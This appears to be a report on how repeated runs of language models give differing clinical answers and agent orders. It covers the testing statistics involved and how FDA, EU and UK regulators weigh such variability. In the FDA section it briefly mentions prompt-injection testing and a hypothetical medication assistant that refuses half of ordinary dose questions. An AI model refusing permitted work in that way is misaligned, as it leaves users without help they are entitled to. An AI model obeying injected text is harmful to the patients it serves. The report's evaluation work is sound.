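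Raw agreement can flatter a model that has few options to choose from. The study therefore also reports Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Pairs of Gemini runs agreed 87.1% of the time. Gemini's kappa of 0.737 implies that about half of all pairs would have agreed by chance, because a few treatments made up most of the recommendations. Kappa was 0.535 for GPT-5.2 and 0.430 for GPT-4o.

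The form of the question also affects consistency. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* tested ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2 on thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. The models gave consistent answers across sessions to about 93% to 95% of the questions that allowed one choice, but to between 72% and 84% of those that allowed several.

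Some researchers have found almost no variation. In *Comparison Between Oculoplastic Surgeons and Two Large Language Models*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a questionnaire about treating thyroid eye disease three times on the same day, and their answers were consistent. The study does not report an agreement rate, and the researchers reduced each response to yes-or-no variables, which would remove many smaller differences.

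Medicine without AI is not uniform either. In the preventive care study, physicians' recommendations varied significantly more than the models' did in every scenario. But differences between physicians are analogous to differences between models, and they do not show how often one physician would change her advice if she saw the same patient again.

Most studies of AI in cancer care do not measure repeatability. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies published from 2023 to 2025 and found that only nine repeated identical queries and only three fully reported settings such as temperature. In a breast cancer study of 362 patients, 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, while in a head and neck cancer study Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The two studies differed in patients and tasks as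 well as models. Only four of the 31 studies systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically serious ones, so in the others a small change in dose could count the same as a switch from surgery to chemotherapy.

### Missing items and steady averages

Runs can also differ in what they leave out. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, used ChatGPT-5.5 to draft checklists of the cost questions that surgeons should discuss with patients before a knee replacement. Experts had listed the necessary items for each patient. For 24 patients, the team generated the checklist three times, and 126 of the 180 necessary items (70%) appeared in all three versions.

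In the main test, which covered 80 patients with one run each, the checklists contained 84.9% of the necessary items. About 85% of necessary items would appear in all three runs if the model always missed the same ones, and about 61% (0.849³) would if it missed items independently at random. The observed 70% lies in between, which suggests that the model missed some items consistently and others only sometimes. This is a rough estimate because the team did not choose the 24 patients at random.

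Ma and colleagues compared the lists with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number that appear in either. If one list has items A, B and C and another has B, C and D, they share two of four items, so the similarity is 0.5. Pairs of runs scored between 0.81 and 0.82 for the necessary items they covered. For one to three of the 24 patients, depending on the pair of runs, the checklist had a safety problem in one run but not the other.

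*Challenges of Auditing* (2026) uses the same measure to separate ordinary variation between runs from the effect of changing how users reach the model. The researchers ask each health question three times through each of two access routes, then calculate the overlap between runs on the same route and between runs on different routes. If both overlaps are 0.7, changing the route has added no variation. A hospital that compares two prompts or two versions of a model also needs to measure the overlap between repeated runs of each one.

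Average scores can hide changes in individual answers, as they did when D'Amario and colleagues compared two computers. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice* reports five attempts by three older models at a 335-question exam. GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% every time but changed its answer on 21% to 33% of the questions from one attempt to the next.

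*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* provides data on changed answers and repeated mistakes in another group of older models. Between two runs, GPT-4o changed its answer on 71 of 237 questions (30%) and repeated a wrong answer on 24 (10%). DeepSeek V3 changed its answer on 13% and repeated a wrong answer on 6%. Model size also affects consistency. Pinhanez and colleagues found that small models typically answered 50% to 85% of benchmark questions consistently, and that medium-sized models did much better.

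Average scores for newer models and more structured tasks are fairly steady too. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), models labelled changes described in radiology reports, and their accuracy scores varied by a standard deviation of less than one percentage point over five runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations. On one measure, GPT-5.4 scored 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5% in three identical rounds, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 36.4%, 40.6% and 40.6%.

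### When the output is an order

The studies so far compared text or a chosen option. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the orders that an AI agent issues. The researchers used MedAgentBench, a test in which an agent reads records on a simulated hospital server and sends requests to it. The server uses FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. They took ten tasks from each of the five groups that can involve writing to the record, such as recording a blood pressure, requesting a referral or replacing magnesium when a patient's level is low.

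They ran each of the 50 tasks five times with each of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at temperatures of both 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. They avoided a temperature of zero because both models then gave identical output every time when the computer handled one request at a time.

The researchers first had to decide when two orders are the same. They compared the complete set of orders from each run, including all the data in each order and the endpoint, which is the address on the server that receives it. If two runs differed in any of this, the task counted as divergent. They then looked for three kinds of difference:

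- **Omission:** the agent issues an order in some runs and none in others.
- **Endpoint divergence:** runs that issue orders send them to different addresses.
- **Clinical-content divergence:** runs that issue orders differ in the test or procedure code, the recorded value, the drug, or the dose, unit, rate or route.

Differences in timestamps, workflow status or the label on the same code do not count as clinical differences. For example, two referrals with the same procedure code are clinically the same even if one is labelled "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and the other "Orthopedic surgery referral".

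The address matters because the server may reject an order sent to the wrong one. When the team sent an identical order to two addresses that the agents had used, the server created the order at one and returned an error at the other. During the benchmark, however, orders are never passed on to the server, so the agent gets a success message whenever the data are readable. An agent that chose the wrong address therefore had no reason to try again.

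The table counts only tasks in which the agent issued an order in at least one of the five runs.

| | Qwen3-4B at 0.05 | Qwen3-4B at 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed in any way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing in some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different endpoints | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different clinical content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
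| Pass/fail result changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

At the higher temperature, Llama's orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks. It left out the order in some runs of 26 tasks, and in 28 tasks it changed the code (23 tasks), a recorded value (18), the drug (5) or the dose (3). Some tasks fall into more than one of these categories.

In one task the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118 systolic over 77 diastolic. One run stored "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, another stored 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and a third stored 77 under the diastolic code. In a magnesium task, one run ordered a gram of the drug, while another recorded an observation and ordered nothing.

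Many missing orders left no obvious sign. In the 26 Llama tasks with omissions, 72 runs issued no order, and in 61 of those the agent declared that it had finished. A few of these runs may have been right to issue no order, because three of the five groups of tasks call for one only if a laboratory result is low or out of date. In some tasks, the error may instead be the order that another run placed.

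MedAgentBench normally scores one attempt at each task as a pass or a fail. In 22 of Llama's 43 divergent tasks, all five runs got the same score although their orders differed. The same was true of all ten of Qwen's divergent tasks at the higher temperature. Across both models and temperatures, 38 tasks had differing orders but the same score, and in 36 of them all five runs failed. A missing referral, a referral sent to the wrong address and a referral with the wrong code each count as a fail. These are different problems for a hospital because a clinician who reviews orders on a screen can notice a wrong code but has nothing to look at when the order is missing.

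The remaining two tasks passed in every run, and the runs differed only in a label. No agent in the study passed all five runs of a task while changing what it ordered. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown agents failing inconsistently, and that testing whether agents also succeed inconsistently would require stronger models. Qwen recorded the blood pressure correctly in every run of all ten tasks, at both temperatures.

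The researchers write that their results establish that such divergence occurs, "not that any rate generalises". Both models have fewer than ten billion weights, and the researchers had compressed them to fit on a single consumer graphics card. When they repeated the Qwen test with less compression, orders still differed in 12 of 22 tasks. The endpoint errors disappeared, but omissions rose from four tasks to 12. The agents also had to write their own server requests, which caused many of the errors. A later version of the benchmark provides tools that do this for them. The study has no comparable figures for the larger commercial models or for the order-drafting products that Epic and Oracle sell.

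The number of runs also affects these counts, because a task counts as divergent if even one run differs. Suppose an agent leaves out an order in 10% of runs. Five runs will include both outcomes about 41% of the time, and ten runs about 65% of the time, although the agent has not changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs of runs whose orders differ. In this example, that share would average 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) for any number of runs. In their data, it rose with temperature from 8% to 29% for Qwen and from 33% to 78% for Llama.

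### How many runs a test needs

Five runs were enough to reveal differences this common, but rare dangerous answers need far more. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, a study of chatbot advice on a childhood bleeding disorder, recommends repeating high-risk questions at least three to five times. That is better than asking once. If a dangerous answer has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is:

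1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test of five runs would miss an answer that appears in 2% of runs about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If n runs produce no failures, the highest failure rate that is still plausible is the value p that would give this result only 5% of the time. This is the upper 95% confidence limit. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

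| Runs without a failure | Chance of seeing a 2% fault | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 45% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 150 | 95% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.0% | 1% |

After five runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. A common shortcut, the rule of three, estimates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of runs. It is too pessimistic for five runs but works well for about 30 or more. To show with the same confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

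These limits apply only to the case, model version and settings tested. A tester who asks about one child's paracetamol dose 300 times learns almost nothing about how the model would answer for a child with liver disease. The runs must also be independent, but those made within a few minutes of each other may share the same server conditions. This is one reason to follow the bleeding disorder study's advice to repeat questions on different dates and after major updates.

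When many patients are each tested several times, runs on the same patient tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the total number of runs by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per patient and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same patient. With 50 patients, five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 250 runs provide about as much information as 83 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3.6%, compared with 1.2% for 250 independent runs. If every patient gets the same result in all five runs, the correlation is 1 and the limit rises to about 6%, the same as for 50 patients tested once. A hospital with a fixed budget therefore learns more about the overall failure rate by testing more patients than by repeating runs on the same ones, but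 it still needs some repeats to tell whether a failure happens every time or only in some runs.

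## How regulators grade the risk and what they ask for

How much testing a product needs depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and on who would catch the error. Regulators are still working out how to judge this for generative models, and their documents differ in legal force. Companies must obey statutes and EU regulations. Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law but does not bind them. A proposal or discussion paper has no legal force unless an agency or legislature acts on it.

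### When software falls outside US device law

US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a software function of this kind is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
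- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional or gives her recommendations.
- It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) notes that the guidance also covers enforcement discretion, where the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements. The revised guidance extends this discretion to some tools that give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

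The exemption covers only advice for professionals, so a chatbot that tells patients what to do does not qualify. Legal 500 warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim may also change a product's status, even if its model stays the same.

Variable output makes the fourth condition harder to apply. Suppose a tool recommends an antibiotic for pneumonia and shows a passage from a guideline. The doctor can review the basis for this output by checking that the passage names the drug and that the drug suits her patient's allergies and kidney function. But she can't tell whether the tool would recommend a different drug from the same passage if it were run again.

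The model also generates its explanation token by token. It may write "because the patient is allergic to penicillin" even if the allergy did not affect its choice, and it may give a different reason for the same drug in the next run. Quoted guidelines and patient data are a better basis for review because the doctor can check them against the originals.

A developer that relies on the policy on single recommendations needs to know how often its tool's recommendation changes between runs. If only one drug is appropriate and two runs name different drugs, at least one run is wrong.

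The statute does not require software to give the same output every time. A variable model can qualify for the exemption if clinicians can check each output against its sources, while a repeatable calculator may not if its formula is hidden. Independent review can also catch an error that recurs every time, such as the 600 mg paracetamol dose, if the clinician looks up the correct range. The exemption depends on whether the clinician can review the basis for the output, not on how well clinicians do so in practice.

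### The FDA's two axes of risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes. The paper leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the ideas it discusses.

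Formal guidance may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later. Until then, the agency set policy through its decisions on individual products.

The 2026 paper grades each function of a device on two axes. The first is the function's activity and how independently it acts, in four steps:

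1. **Non-directive information**, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
2. **Action-directing information**, such as pointed advice to seek emergency care.
3. **Action under a clinician's supervision.**
4. **Fully autonomous action.**

The second axis is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device applications, describes several of the FDA's examples. These are marked with an asterisk in the table, and the other cells contain illustrative examples.

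| What the function does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives non-directive information | Explains a routine cholesterol result | Reports a measurement that the doctor can't check and uses to set a dose |
| Directs an action | Advises hydrocortisone for poison ivy* | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin* |
| Acts under supervision | Queues an acne cream for a doctor's approval | Queues an insulin dose for a doctor's approval |
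| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat* | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke* |

Risk rises towards the bottom right of the grid. A product can move on the grid even if its model doesn't change. Nolla's acne app, for example, acts under supervision while a physician reviews each prescription before it is sent. When the physician instead checks prescriptions weekly, after they are sent, the app comes much closer to autonomous action.

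The same output may also carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist, according to lawyers at the US firm WSGR. Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive in the FDA's view. The agency would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can end with instructions.

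The FDA counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary escalation as harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain and 50 of them need emergency care. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital misses no emergencies but causes 950 unnecessary visits. One that tells each person to stay at home in 10% of runs would miss about five of the 50 emergencies. If all 1,000 people asked again, it would miss a different group of about five.

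Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which considers the probability and severity of harm. In her reading, more autonomy means less oversight and so a higher probability of harm. But that probability also depends on how often the model produces a wrong output, which the grid does not measure. Two insulin advisers could occupy the same cell even if one gives a dangerous dose in 1 run out of 20 and the other in 1 out of 20,000, so testing has to distinguish them.

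In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria. It argues that the line between non-directive and action-directing output is unclear, and that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around categories instead of risks. It also opposes any presumption that tools for patients are riskier.

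Variable output strengthens the case for clearer criteria. A symptom checker might give information on one run ("chest pain can have serious causes") and direct an action on the next ("go to the emergency department now"). A developer would have to grade the tool by its most directive outputs or measure how often they occur.

The Chamber's argument about patients is weaker, because a patient at home usually has no clinician to catch a wrong answer. That is a reason to grade many patient-facing functions as higher risk. The Chamber is right, though, that information to discuss at a later appointment is less risky than advice to change a medicine today.

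Covington also notes that the paper does not settle which functions count as devices, how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

### Tests for variable output

The FDA is considering an approach to premarket evidence modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that generative AI devices accept open-ended inputs and can give different outputs for similar inputs, so nobody can test every case. A developer would instead test the device on a range of competencies, then confirm that it works in realistic conditions.

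The FDA would evaluate the finished device, including its prompts, retrieved documents, safeguards and user interface. A high score for the underlying model would not be enough, since each of these parts can change the output.

Innolitics lists ten elements for the first stage, benchmarking. The developer would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. Four of the ten directly concern variation.

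**Robustness, reliability and reproducibility** covers repeated runs, paraphrased questions, reordered input and long conversations. A device needs testing with both repeated runs and paraphrases, because D'Amario and colleagues found that a small change in the prompt altered many answers even with greedy decoding.

**Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral** concerns whether the device's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it passes difficult cases to a clinician. If a device reports 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 90 should be right. The FDA would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Repeated runs alone can't reveal such errors, because the device makes them consistently.

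**Scope maintenance** tests whether the device keeps to its intended use. Testers would try to push it out of scope with emotional pressure, long conversations or prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads). Refusing too much also counts as a failure, so a medication assistant that refused half of ordinary questions about doses would fail even if it never left its scope.

**Agentic competencies** apply to systems that carry out several steps or use other software. Such a system should plan within safe limits, recognise when a tool has failed, and stop for human approval before an irreversible action. The agents in Bellibatlu and colleagues' study sent orders to the wrong address and received a success message, which shows why tool errors matter.

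Human checkpoints need many test runs if the model decides when to stop for approval. An agent that skips the checkpoint in 1 run out of 200 has about a 97.5% chance of passing five test runs. Developers can avoid this weakness by using ordinary software to block the action until a clinician approves it.

Lenz's more basic objection is that the paper does not explain how to write requirements for varied outputs. Under existing practice, a developer derives its pass marks from the requirements it set when designing the device. The paracetamol calculator has a simple requirement, which is that it must return 270 mg for a weight of 18 kg. For a generative model, a developer could require every dose to fall between 10 and 15 mg per kilogram and the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate to be below 1%, but the paper sets no such numbers. Meeting that limit would take about 300 independent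 test cases without a failure.

The FDA would expect developers to set their methods and pass marks in advance, and to use judges independent of both the developer and the company that made the model. A language model could serve as a judge if it met the same independence requirement. Innolitics, which has long campaigned for this, used a panel of three AI judges in its own benchmark and accepted the majority verdict.

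A majority vote among three judges reduces random mistakes. If each judge is wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8%. Voting does not help when all three make the same mistake about a drug, so human experts still need to check a sample of the verdicts.

Public test sets also have weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions during training, leading models may all score near the maximum, and the questions may not resemble real patients. WSGR reports that the FDA is asking whether outside organisations could keep test data secret from developers.

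The second stage, clinical confirmation, has five possible methods, from least to most demanding:

1. Testing the device on real patient data from the past.
2. Shadow deployment, in which the device processes current cases but clinicians do not see its outputs.
3. Conversations with trained actors who play patients.
4. Review of real cases by clinicians.
5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

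Shadow deployment is useful for studying variation because developers can run each case many times without affecting anyone's care, but it cannot show how clinicians would respond to the outputs. WSGR notes that the FDA may sometimes want to evaluate the clinician and the device as a team, or compare the device with the care patients would otherwise receive, which might be a long wait for a specialist.

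Not every device would need a prospective study, and the FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes. The Chamber wants the agency to stop referring to general "competency" and to test specific tasks under defined conditions. This would also make repeated runs easier to interpret, since a pass mark for one dosing task is clearer than a score for clinical knowledge.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

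In the most disputed part of the paper, the device centre asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the developer monitors it more closely after sale. According to WSGR, the developer could do this by repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes to the model, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, or tracking signs of worsening performance.

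Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring continues as patients and software change. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because it sells services to developers and proposed the same trade to an FDA advisory committee in 2024.

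The statistical part of its argument is sound. A device with a dangerous fault in 0.5% of cases has about a 22% chance of passing a 300-patient test without the fault appearing. A study done before launch also can't detect a change that the vendor makes a year later.

But monitoring finds faults only after patients have been exposed to them. If the same device handles 10,000 cases a month, it will produce about 50 dangerous outputs. Reviewers who check 100 random cases have a 39% chance of seeing at least one, assuming they recognise it, and those who check 1,000 have a 99% chance. Relying on monitoring is therefore easier to defend for an acne cream than for insulin, where one error can cause serious harm before the next review.

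Variation also complicates the nightly comparison that Innolitics recommends for detecting changes that vendors make. If the nightly scores are normally distributed and the software raises an alarm whenever a score is more than two standard deviations from the average, a stable system will cause about 17 false alarms a year. Averaging several runs each night would not reduce the number of false alarms under the same rule, but running a confirmatory test after each alarm would.

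Lenz doubts that the FDA will, in practice, let data collected after sale fill some gaps in the evidence. Earlier guidance already allowed this, but in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to use the option. She adds that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Current quality rules require a device to be verified again after a design change, but a generative device may drift even when its design stays the same.

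The FDA accepted public comments until 19 October 2026 under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. It received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that commenters included patients, care providers and medical technology companies.

Provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. They argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Their position matters when regulators accept weaker evidence before sale, because someone then has to pay for the reviewers and act on what they find. If hospitals took on that work, they would bear part of the cost of the weaker evidence.

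Similar disagreements had arisen earlier. Healthcare Dive reported that when the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies preferred the existing rules. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in January, in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, that the industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways.

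The government has not announced a decision on the trade. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency wants to understand the challenges of these devices and "inform the development of future guidance".

MedTech Dive also states that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics cites a possible counterexample, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In this product, a language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical action under a clinician's supervision. This design limits how much variation in the model's output can affect treatment, although the model could still misinterpret what the patient says and pass the wrong information to the protocol.

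To address changes to models from outside vendors, the FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a developer would describe its model's training data and known failures and commit to announcing updates. Device companies could refer to this file in their own applications. The paper acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose such information, so a device company may still need a contract that requires notice of updates.

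Congress may also change the rules. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The draft would also divide oversight of AI health products between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. It is open for comment until 1 December 2026 and has no legal force.

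### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale, which it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Four articles of the Act are especially relevant to variable output.

| Article | What the Act requires | What variable output adds |
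|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system automatically logs events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | A log that omits the output or the model version may not explain a wrong dose |
| 13, instructions for use | The provider states the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks | An average accuracy can hide answers that change between runs |
| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | An overseer who sees one run cannot tell whether another would differ |
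| 15, accuracy and robustness | The system reaches an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and performs consistently throughout its life | Steady accuracy does not guarantee steady answers |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, since the Act has no specific test for differences between runs. Article 15 requires consistent performance, which is less strict than requiring identical output. A regulator that looked only at GPT-3.5's steady scores on the radiation biology exam would call the model consistent, even though its answers changed.

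Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, in proportion to its risk, and to make those people aware of automation bias. It does not require a clinician to approve every output, so the law can allow a system to act before a person reviews what it did, provided that this oversight is adequate for the harm the system could cause.

The Act originally applied these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postpones them to 2 August 2028. It postpones them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage.

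In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's list of regulated products. If this is adopted, the articles in the table would no longer apply to medical devices directly, but the Commission could introduce similar requirements through device law.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies, so the postponement does not leave a gap in the law. The regulation requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. A manufacturer could arguably meet this standard with a tool that rewords a patient leaflet differently in every run, but would find it much harder to justify a dose calculator whose result changed between runs.

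### The UK's regulatory sandbox

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is exploring these problems through the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies and the regulator test products together to learn what evidence future rules should require. The sandbox does not replace the UK's binding device regulations, and taking part does not count as approval.

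In December 2024, the MHRA announced the first group of products in its pilot, including two relevant uses of generative AI. Philips proposed a tool that writes the summary at the end of a radiology report, and AutoMedica proposed one that answers clinicians' questions from approved guidelines. The pilot examined errors and hallucinations in generated text as a regulatory problem.

The guideline tool and the radiology summary tool need different evidence. A tester can check a guideline answer against its source passage, and repeat the question to see whether the answer changes. A radiology summary has no single correct wording, so experts first have to decide which differences matter. It may be acceptable for a summary to leave out a harmless cyst, but omitting a possible tumour in even 1 run out of 50 is a serious fault.

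## Setting and declaring operating limits

Operating limits are the inputs, patients, tasks, versions and settings for which a developer has tested a system and a hospital may use it. Developers can build some limits into the product so that its outputs vary in fewer ways. They have to document the rest, and the hospital has to follow those limits.

### Narrowing what the system can do

The simplest measures are a low temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, and a fixed output format. In a fixed format, the model fills in named fields, such as drug, dose and unit, instead of writing free text. Ordinary software can then reject an output with a missing unit or an impossible dose, but it can't detect a plausible dose that is wrong for the patient.

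*Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested both measures together on three open models with 12 to 21 billion weights. Each model was given six invented emergency cases that unfolded in three steps. At a temperature of 0.2, it filled in a form with probabilities for ten diagnoses and eight actions, such as giving antibiotics or moving the patient to intensive care. Harada made small changes to the prompt, such as adding a polite phrase or asking for a shorter answer, and checked whether the top action changed.

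By the third step, the action changed in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and its instructions. Part of this could be ordinary variation between runs, because the temperature was above zero. The study did not assess whether the actions were right.

The forms were also unreliable. At the third step, 27% of those from gpt-oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI, were invalid, and the share rose to 40% when Harada added instructions meant to stabilise the answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B always returned a valid form, but its listed first choice was the action it gave the highest probability only about 39% of the time. A hospital program that reads one field could therefore order something different from a program that reads the other. The stabilising instructions reduced Gemma's sensitivity to wording by 27% but barely affected the other two models, so a developer needs to test such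 instructions on the exact model it will use.

Restricting retrieval to approved sources, such as a hospital's own guidelines, keeps irrelevant pages out of the model's input. If the developer also freezes the library, new documents can't change the answer, but the library will slowly go out of date. The model can still misread a passage or pick either of two drugs that the guideline allows. OpenEvidence works from curated sources, yet its antibiotic choices varied between runs in Russo's experiment.

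Voting is a more direct way to reduce variation. Software runs the model several times on the same input and keeps the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each run independently has a probability p of being right. The chance that at least three runs out of five are right is:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each of five independent runs is right 80% of the time, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five are right are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if the model gives the wrong answer in 60% of runs for a particular patient, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time, and adding more runs increases that percentage.

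| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 15 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |

A model with an average accuracy of 80% may be more accurate for some patients than for others. Out of 1,000 patients, it might be right 90% of the time for 800 and 40% of the time for the other 200. A single run for each patient would give 800 right answers. Taking the majority answer from five runs would raise the total to about 857, compared with 942 if every patient had an 80% chance of a right answer. Wrong answers among the 200 harder patients would rise from 120 to about 137.

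Developers can instead require all five runs to agree and pass every other case to a clinician. For a patient whose runs are wrong 60% of the time, this cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 68% to 8%, but a clinician has to handle the case 91% of the time. Voting also helps only if the runs can differ. At a temperature of zero, all five may give the same answer.

A deterministic rule removes variation from the final calculation. The language model collects the facts, and ordinary software applies the rule to them to calculate the dose. The dose may still be wrong if the rule is wrong or the model supplies the wrong facts.

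### UpDoc's fixed insulin protocol

The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes, on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. A clinician first sets the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose target and rules for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking. The software then calculates the next dose from these reports and the clinician's settings.

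Several limits apply whatever the patient says in the conversation. Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, a dose can change by no more than 20% at a time. Increases come 3 to 10 days apart, depending on the insulin, and repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

The 20% cap limits each change but not the total change. Three increases of 20% would raise a dose of 30 units to about 52, so the maximum dose in the clinician's plan is just as important as the cap.

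The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin calculator with keypad entry. The company tested its software, cybersecurity and ease of use, but ran no clinical tests for the application. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* names a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service" and requires future changes to "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic".

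Neither FDA document mentions a language model, and the public FDA record gives no model, version or temperature. The claim that the device uses a language model comes from the company and from press reports. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traces these accounts back to 2024, when UpDoc reportedly used several models, including GPT-4. In June 2026 UpDoc announced clearance of a platform with patient-facing language models, but Innolitics could not tell whether this was the same device. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) treats the clearance as a narrow one for language models. The FDA documents support only the conclusion that the agency accepted voice and chat as ways to enter data into a fixed insulin calculator.

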